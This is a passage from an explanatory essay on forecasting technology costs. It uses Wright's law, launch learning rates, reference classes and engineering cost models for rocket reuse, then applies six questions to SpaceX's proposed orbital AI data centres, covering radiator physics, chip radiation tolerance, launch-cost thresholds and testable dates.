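Price forecasts from Wright's law are also not very sensitive to errors in expected sales. If the forecaster had expected one million electric cars in 2020 instead of ten million, the predicted pack price would only have doubled. Way and colleagues' hindcasts for batteries were reasonable, with most later prices inside the 95% range, but they used actual later production, which a forecaster in 2012 would have had to guess.

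### Launch costs

Battery makers produce millions of nearly identical cells, and the total number ever made can double in a year or two. A rocket that has flown 60 times and flies six times a year will take ten years to double its total number of flights.

Terzi and Nicoli estimated learning rates from 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. Within a family of rockets, the cost per kilogram fell by only about 6% for each doubling of the payload launched, or 8% since the end of the Cold War. For the rocket in the example, that is a saving of 6 to 8% in ten years. ULA and Arianespace were right not to expect large savings from building more of the same rocket.

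Terzi and Nicoli found a much higher rate, 21.2%, for the whole industry. The average cost fell from about $87,000 per kilogram in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, in 2024 dollars. Most of the fall since 1995 has come from customers moving their payloads to cheaper rockets. For example, if one rocket costs $10,000 per kilogram and another $4,000, and the cheaper one's share of payload rises from 20% to 80%, the average falls by 41% even though neither rocket has become cheaper.

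A forecaster who applied the industry's 21.2% to a single rocket would therefore expect its costs to fall about three times too fast. Yearly payload grew by an average of 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. Someone who assumed that total payload would grow at that rate from 2012 would have expected launch to become only about 16% cheaper across the industry by 2025.

Terzi and Nicoli ran a hindcast from 2015 and got better results. When they assumed that payload would keep growing at its 30-year average rate, actual costs stayed within the margin of error until 2023. That is respectable for an industry average, but nobody could have used it to predict which rocket would be cheap or whether its booster would come back.

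They also found that costs began falling faster in 2010, which they attribute to Falcon 9's partial reuse. But the first reflight came seven years later, so the low price of the expendable Falcon 9 is a better explanation. Because their cost figures come largely from public sources and assume full loads, they can't separate the effect of reuse from that of SpaceX's low manufacturing costs.

Reuse also makes it unclear whether to count boosters or flights. The Block 5 has had 58 boosters and about 640 flights. Starting from the tenth of each, the number of flights has doubled six times and the number of boosters two and a half times.

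### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of similar past cases, which a forecaster uses to estimate how often something succeeds. The forecaster finds the success rate in the class, then adjusts it for whatever is special about the new case. With so few rockets to count, a raw success rate is often 0 or 100%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a less extreme estimate by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

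P = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Here n is the number of cases and s is the number of successes. The table applies the rule to classes that someone could have chosen in 2012.

| Reference class in 2012 | What counts as success | Record | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable launchers in service: the Shuttle | Cheaper than expendable rockets | 0 of 1 | 33% |
| Reusable launcher projects that built hardware: Shuttle, Delta Clipper, VentureStar, K-1 | Cheaper than expendable rockets | 0 of 4 | 17% |
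| Uncrewed boosters recovered after orbital launches: the Shuttle's solid boosters | Flew again | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Rocket vehicles built to fly repeatedly: X-15, Shuttle orbiter, DC-X | Flew again | 3 of 3 | 80% |
| SpaceX projects: Falcon 1, Falcon 9, Dragon, Falcon 5, parachute recovery | Worked | 3 of 5 | 57% |

The estimates range from 17 to 80%, and small changes to a reference class can change them a lot. For example, leaving out Falcon 5, a rocket that SpaceX announced and then dropped in favour of Falcon 9, raises the estimate for SpaceX from 57 to 67%.

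Much of the disagreement comes from how success is defined. The classes with high estimates concern whether a vehicle can fly again, and those with low estimates concern whether reuse saves money. In 2012, a forecaster could expect SpaceX to refly a booster and still doubt that doing so would be cheaper. The most relevant class for the cost question, liquid-fuelled boosters reflown after an orbital launch, was empty. Laplace's rule gives 50% for an empty class, but that figure only reflects the lack of data.

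The same difficulty arises with electric cars. A forecaster could have grouped them with earlier alternatives to petrol cars, such as steam cars, the electric cars of 1900 and the EV1, all of which had disappeared, or with products whose most expensive component was steadily getting cheaper, such as laptops and solar panels. The second class was better because it was relevant to the sceptics' objection about the cost of the battery. A forecaster could have given that reason in 2012, but could also have given plausible reasons for choosing the first class.

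### Engineering cost models

An engineering cost model builds up a price from the machine's parts. Analysts estimate the cost of each part from its weight, its complexity and what similar parts have cost. They add labour, then spread the fixed costs over an assumed number of flights.

Such a model can be badly wrong about a company that works differently from its predecessors. In 2011 NASA used its cost model to estimate that Falcon 9 should have cost about $4 billion to develop as a traditional NASA programme, or $1.7 billion as a commercial one. SpaceX had spent about $300 million, plus $90 million on Falcon 1. The Shuttle's planners had made the opposite mistake, predicting a cost per flight several times too low, so always adjusting the estimates in one direction wouldn't fix these models.

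The assumed flight rate can matter just as much. In an example with invented figures, an expendable rocket has fixed costs of $400 million a year and uses $40 million of hardware on each flight. Reuse adds $100 million a year for ships, staff and workshops, and saves $15 million a flight after refurbishment costs.

| Flights a year | Expendable, per flight | Reusable, per flight | Saving from reuse |
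|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $120m | $125m | −4% |
| 8 | $90m | $87.5m | 3% |
| 20 | $60m | $50m | 17% |
| 40 | $50m | $37.5m | 25% |
| 165 | $42m | $28m | 34% |

With the same technology and the same price for every part, reuse is barely worthwhile at the Air Force's eight flights a year but cuts the cost by a third at the 165 flights Falcon 9 made in 2025.

Analysts usually treat the flight rate as an input that the rocket's designers can't influence, but SpaceX raised its own by launching Starlink satellites. An analyst in 2012 could have run the model at 165 flights a year, but would have had trouble justifying the number.

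For electric cars, a cost model worked better when combined with a learning curve. When only cars are counted, Wright's law gives $212 per kWh for 2020. At that figure, the earlier price-gap equation puts the extra cost of a car with a 60 kWh battery at about $8,700, down from about $84,000 in 2010. Booster refurbishment had no past trend to extend in 2012.

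## Data centres in orbit: a disputed technology today

In the prospectus for its 2026 share sale, SpaceX cited its record with reusable boosters in support of a much larger plan to move AI computing into orbit on its rockets. It described its first booster landing as something "many deemed impossible", but the main critics of booster reuse had accepted that landing was possible and doubted that it would pay. Most informed critics of orbital data centres similarly think the satellites could work but doubt that computing in orbit will soon be cheaper than computing on the ground.

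### The plan and its critics

SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. It expects to start launching satellites that run AI models "as early as 2028" and aims eventually to add 100 GW of computing power a year. Its two large data centres around Memphis together provide about 1 GW. Each year's satellites would weigh about a million tonnes, whereas everything SpaceX had launched by March 2026 weighed about 7,400 tonnes in total. At 100 tonnes per launch, the capacity the prospectus gives for the current Starship, this would take 10,000 launches a year, or about 27 a day.

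SpaceX showed its first design, AI1, in June. According to The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026), it has a 70 m wingspan, a liquid-cooled radiator and 150 kW of computing power. In November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites to use radio frequencies, approved up to a million satellites for the network, called Starmind. But SpaceX's goal of adding 100 GW a year would require a fleet of more than three million satellites of AI1's size, if each lasts five years.

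The satellites would follow the line between day and night, where the Sun shines almost all the time. SpaceX says a solar panel in orbit can generate more than five times as much energy as one on the ground. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the AI strategy research group Forethought, puts the advantage over a good ground site at three to five times. Orbital data centres also need no land and no grid connection, which American developers can wait up to five years to get.

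Free electricity alone would save little. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, estimates that a 1 GW data centre on the ground costs $35 to 60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Five years of free energy would save $3 billion, or 5 to 9% of the construction cost. The site's electrical equipment costs $14 to 18 billion, so avoiding it would save more, but a satellite has to carry its own power equipment.

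The best-known critic is Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, which competes with xAI. In February he called the idea "ridiculous" under current conditions because of launch costs and the difficulty of maintenance, according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*. He added, "It will make sense someday." In July, after Musk called him a scammer, Altman replied, "homeboy you're the one selling public market investors on short-term space datacenters", as quoted in Webull's *Sam Altman Just Criticized SpaceX's Data Centers in Space*. Musk answered that SpaceX would start flying the data centres. Altman has an interest in the dispute, but he doesn't reject the technology. He had considered buying a rocket company to put data centres in orbit himself, according to Fortune (2026).

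Other opponents worry about side effects. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the American Astronomical Society objected to the effect on the night sky and the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, wanted a review of the pollution from satellites burning up. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 t of satellites re-entering each year warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C. SpaceX's goal implies a hundred times that mass. The FCC ruled that such effects were outside its jurisdiction, so a later government or another regulator could still restrict the plan.

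Six questions that mattered for boosters or electric cars help to judge a disputed technology like this one.

### Does physics allow it?

The usual physical objection concerns heat. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, and in space there is no air or water to carry it away. A satellite can only radiate it, at a rate given by the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = A·σ·T⁴

P is the power radiated in watts, A is the area of the radiating surface, T is its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. For AI1's 150 kW and a radiator at 60 °C, or 333 K:

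A = 150,000 / (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴) ≈ 215 m²

A flat panel radiates from both faces, so it needs only about 108 m², less than half a tennis court. A real radiator must be larger because its surface is imperfect and it absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) calculates that a radiator needs 2,500 m² per megawatt, or 375 m² for 150 kW, which is less than half the area of the solar panels in the same design.

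A hotter radiator can be much smaller. Van Berkel quotes Musk saying that AI chips are designed to run at 370 K (97 °C). Running at that temperature would cut the radiator area in the example by a third. This looks optimistic, since Forethought says modern chips slow down at about 85 °C and need coolant that is cooler still, at perhaps 40 to 60 °C. Engineers could instead use a large, cool radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes mounting the chips on the solar panels, whose backs would shed 370 W per square metre at 20 to 30 °C. Van Berkel expects a square metre of panel to generate about 400 W, so each panel could come close to cooling its own chips.

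Physics therefore allows orbital data centres, as it allowed reusable boosters and the Hyperloop. The harder problem is making the radiators light enough.

### Which parts have already worked?

Small computers of the kind an orbital data centre would use have run in orbit. Forethought lists Starcloud-1, a 60 kg satellite launched in 2025 with one of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and a group of 12 Chinese satellites that ran a language model from the technology company Alibaba. On 1 October 2026 Google launched a refrigerator-sized satellite, built with the satellite company Planet Labs, that carries four of Google's own AI chips (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). SpaceX already operates about 9,600 Starlink satellites, which exchange data by laser.

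The radiation objection has weakened. TechRadar reported the view that modern AI chips cannot survive in space, and that radiation-hardened chips are too far behind to replace them. Google tested an ordinary AI chip in a proton beam and found no permanent faults up to 15,000 rad (a unit of radiation dose). In low orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, the chip would receive about 750 rad over five years. Doses are larger in higher orbits, but *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) estimates 1,000 rad a year at 1,600 km, or 5,000 rad over five years, which is still below the level Google tested. Radiation also flips individual bits in memory, but error-correcting codes can repair most of these errors. A beam test can't reproduce years in orbit, so results from Google's satellite will be useful.

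Connecting the satellites is a more serious problem. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks of computers in one building with 8,000 satellites flying in formation. When half the computers send data to the other half, a ground network with even one link per rack can use 4,000 links at once. The satellites could use about 400 if they flew in a cube and 89 if they flew in a flat sheet. Starlink's current lasers are also slow by data-centre standards. He concludes that training the largest models in orbit is unlikely to be competitive, but that inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) may be feasible. SpaceX also emphasises inference in its prospectus.

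Nobody has yet flown a satellite carrying close to 150 kW of AI chips. Like the DC-X landings, the tests so far provide almost no evidence about cost.

### Which objections rest on a number the developer can change?

ULA's estimate that a booster had to fly ten times depended on inputs that SpaceX could improve. The cost objection to orbital data centres also depends on a few inputs, and Turyshev sets out how they combine. Leaving out communications and operations, an orbital data centre can compete only if:

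(L + B) × m ≤ C

- L is the cost of launching a kilogram.
- B is the cost of building a kilogram of satellite.
- m is the satellite's mass per kilowatt of computing power.
- C is the cost of the equivalent infrastructure on the ground, which Turyshev puts at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt.

Turyshev estimates m at 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. At 40 kg, building and launching the satellite can together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. By his figures, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram. SpaceX is aiming for less than 10 kg per kilowatt (more than 100 kW per tonne). The table shows how much that difference affects launch costs.

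| Launch cost per kg | Per kW at 10 kg (SpaceX's goal) | Per kW at 20 kg | Per kW at 40 kg (Turyshev) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,400 | $34,000 | $68,000 | $136,000 |
| $300 | $3,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| $100 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| $50 | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

SpaceX can reduce the mass of its satellites, but its goal of 10 kg per kilowatt is demanding. Current Starlink satellites weigh 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power, by Van Berkel's rough figures. Radiators like those on the International Space Station would weigh 77 kg per kilowatt. Forethought thinks carbon-fibre radiators could radiate about 175 W per kilogram, but even then the radiator alone would weigh 5.7 kg per kilowatt, more than half of SpaceX's target for the whole satellite.

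Cheap launch can't make up for an expensive satellite. At an illustrative build cost of $1,000 per kilogram, a satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt would cost $40,000 per kilowatt before launch, already the top of Turyshev's range for data centres on the ground.

Forethought expects orbital and ground data centres to cost about the same when launch costs fall to around $100 per kilogram. It calculates that Starship could reach $93 if both stages flew ten times and operations and refurbishment cost only $5 million per flight. The Aerospace Corporation's most cautious scenario used $35 million per flight and gave $300 per kilogram. SpaceX has not yet reflown an upper stage, so nobody can tell which estimate is closer.

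The cost of chip failures is also uncertain. Forethought assumes that 9% of the chips fail each year, based on Meta's experience with a large cluster on the ground. Nobody could replace them in orbit, so 38% would have failed after five years. Forethought therefore adds 38% to the cost of launch and of all hardware except the chips. This may be too much, because the satellites would average about 80% of their original capacity over the five years, so launching 25% more satellites at the start would make up for the lost computing. The failure rate in orbit could also differ from the rate on the ground.

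With failures included, Forethought estimates that a 1 GW data centre on the ground with a grid connection would cost $37.6 billion over five years. The orbital version would cost $48.2 billion if launch costs $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, though the two cheaper cases also assume lighter computers. The computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion in every case, so moving to orbit could save no more than 32% even if power, cooling and launch were free. At $100 per kilogram it saves 7%, which is well within the model's margin of error.

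Orbital data centres would lose some of their advantage if developers found faster ways to power sites on the ground, just as hydrogen cars became less competitive when batteries improved. Forethought notes that developers can already avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity from gas or solar power. SpaceX reports in its prospectus that it brought its first Memphis cluster online in 122 days, which weakens its own case on this point.

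### Can trials be cheap and frequent?

SpaceX learned to land boosters on flights that customers had already paid for. Testing computing satellites could also be fairly cheap, because SpaceX can launch a few alongside its Starlink satellites and lose one without losing the rest. Unlike Teledesic's satellites, satellites that only run inference can start work one at a time, using Starlink to reach customers.

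A few dozen satellites could show within a year how often new chips fail, but SpaceX would need years to find out whether failures become more common as the chips age. Training AI models would be harder to test in small steps, because it needs many satellites flying close together.

### Who pays before it is profitable?

SpaceX would pay for most of the early satellites itself, as it did with Starlink. Its AI business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and spent another $12.7 billion on equipment and buildings, far more than Starlink's operating profit could cover. The company now has public shareholders, who may be less patient than private owners. But Musk controls the outcome of shareholder votes, so he can probably keep the project going longer than most chief executives could.

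Demand is a smaller problem than it was for boosters, because an orbital data centre would provide a service that customers already buy in huge quantities. Anthropic, another AI company, agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing on the ground, although either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Customers have little reason to care where the computers are, so they are unlikely to pay extra for orbit. The exception is work that begins in space, such as sorting a satellite's images before sending them down, which Turyshev considers a credible early use.

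### What result, by what date, would count against it?

The FCC's deadlines are too loose to test the plan. Smith reports that SpaceX has to launch only one satellite by November 2033, then 10% of the planned million satellites by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. In its prospectus, SpaceX commits to even less. It warns that the timeline for 100 GW a year may be "difficult or impossible to determine" and that orbital computing may never be commercially viable.

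Musk's forecast is much easier to check. Van Berkel quotes his estimate that space will be the lowest-cost place for AI computing "within 2 to 3 years", or by about the end of 2028. If no satellite of roughly AI1's power has run at full load for several months by then, the forecast will clearly have failed. Altman doesn't expect data centres in orbit to reach a meaningful scale this decade. Forethought also thinks a meaningful share of computing in orbit is unlikely before 2030, but it expects costs to become competitive in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. A failure in 2028 would therefore count against Musk's date but would be weak evidence about the 2030s.

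The longer-range claim needs a different test. Launching many satellites would not prove that they were cheap, because SpaceX, as Forethought points out, has a strategic reason to enter the market early even at a loss. SpaceX's choice of where to run its own AI models would be better evidence, just as its decision to keep recovering boosters on Starlink flights was better evidence about reuse. If Starship's launch costs fall to about $100 per kilogram by 2032 and SpaceX still puts nearly all of its new inference chips on the ground, that would be strong evidence against the economic case, unless regulators were holding the satellites back. If Starship is still expensive in 2032, the predicted dates will have been wrong, but the question of cost will remain open.

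### What "they doubted reuse too" adds

SpaceX's record with reusable boosters makes it more likely that the company will launch working AI satellites and eventually fly Starship cheaply.

A forecaster should count SpaceX's success with Falcon 9 only once. Anyone who expects launch to cost $100 per kilogram is already relying heavily on it, so adding "they doubted reuse too" as a separate argument would count the same evidence twice. That argument, which people also used to defend the Hyperloop, doesn't help estimate how much a radiator weighs, how often chips fail in orbit or how cheap ground sites will become.

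The record of rocket reuse also includes SpaceX's missed dates and overoptimistic price forecasts. Because of the selection effect, one famous expert error is weak evidence that experts are wrong again. The history of reuse supports Altman's position, that the technology may work but will arrive later than Musk expects, about as well as it supports Musk's.
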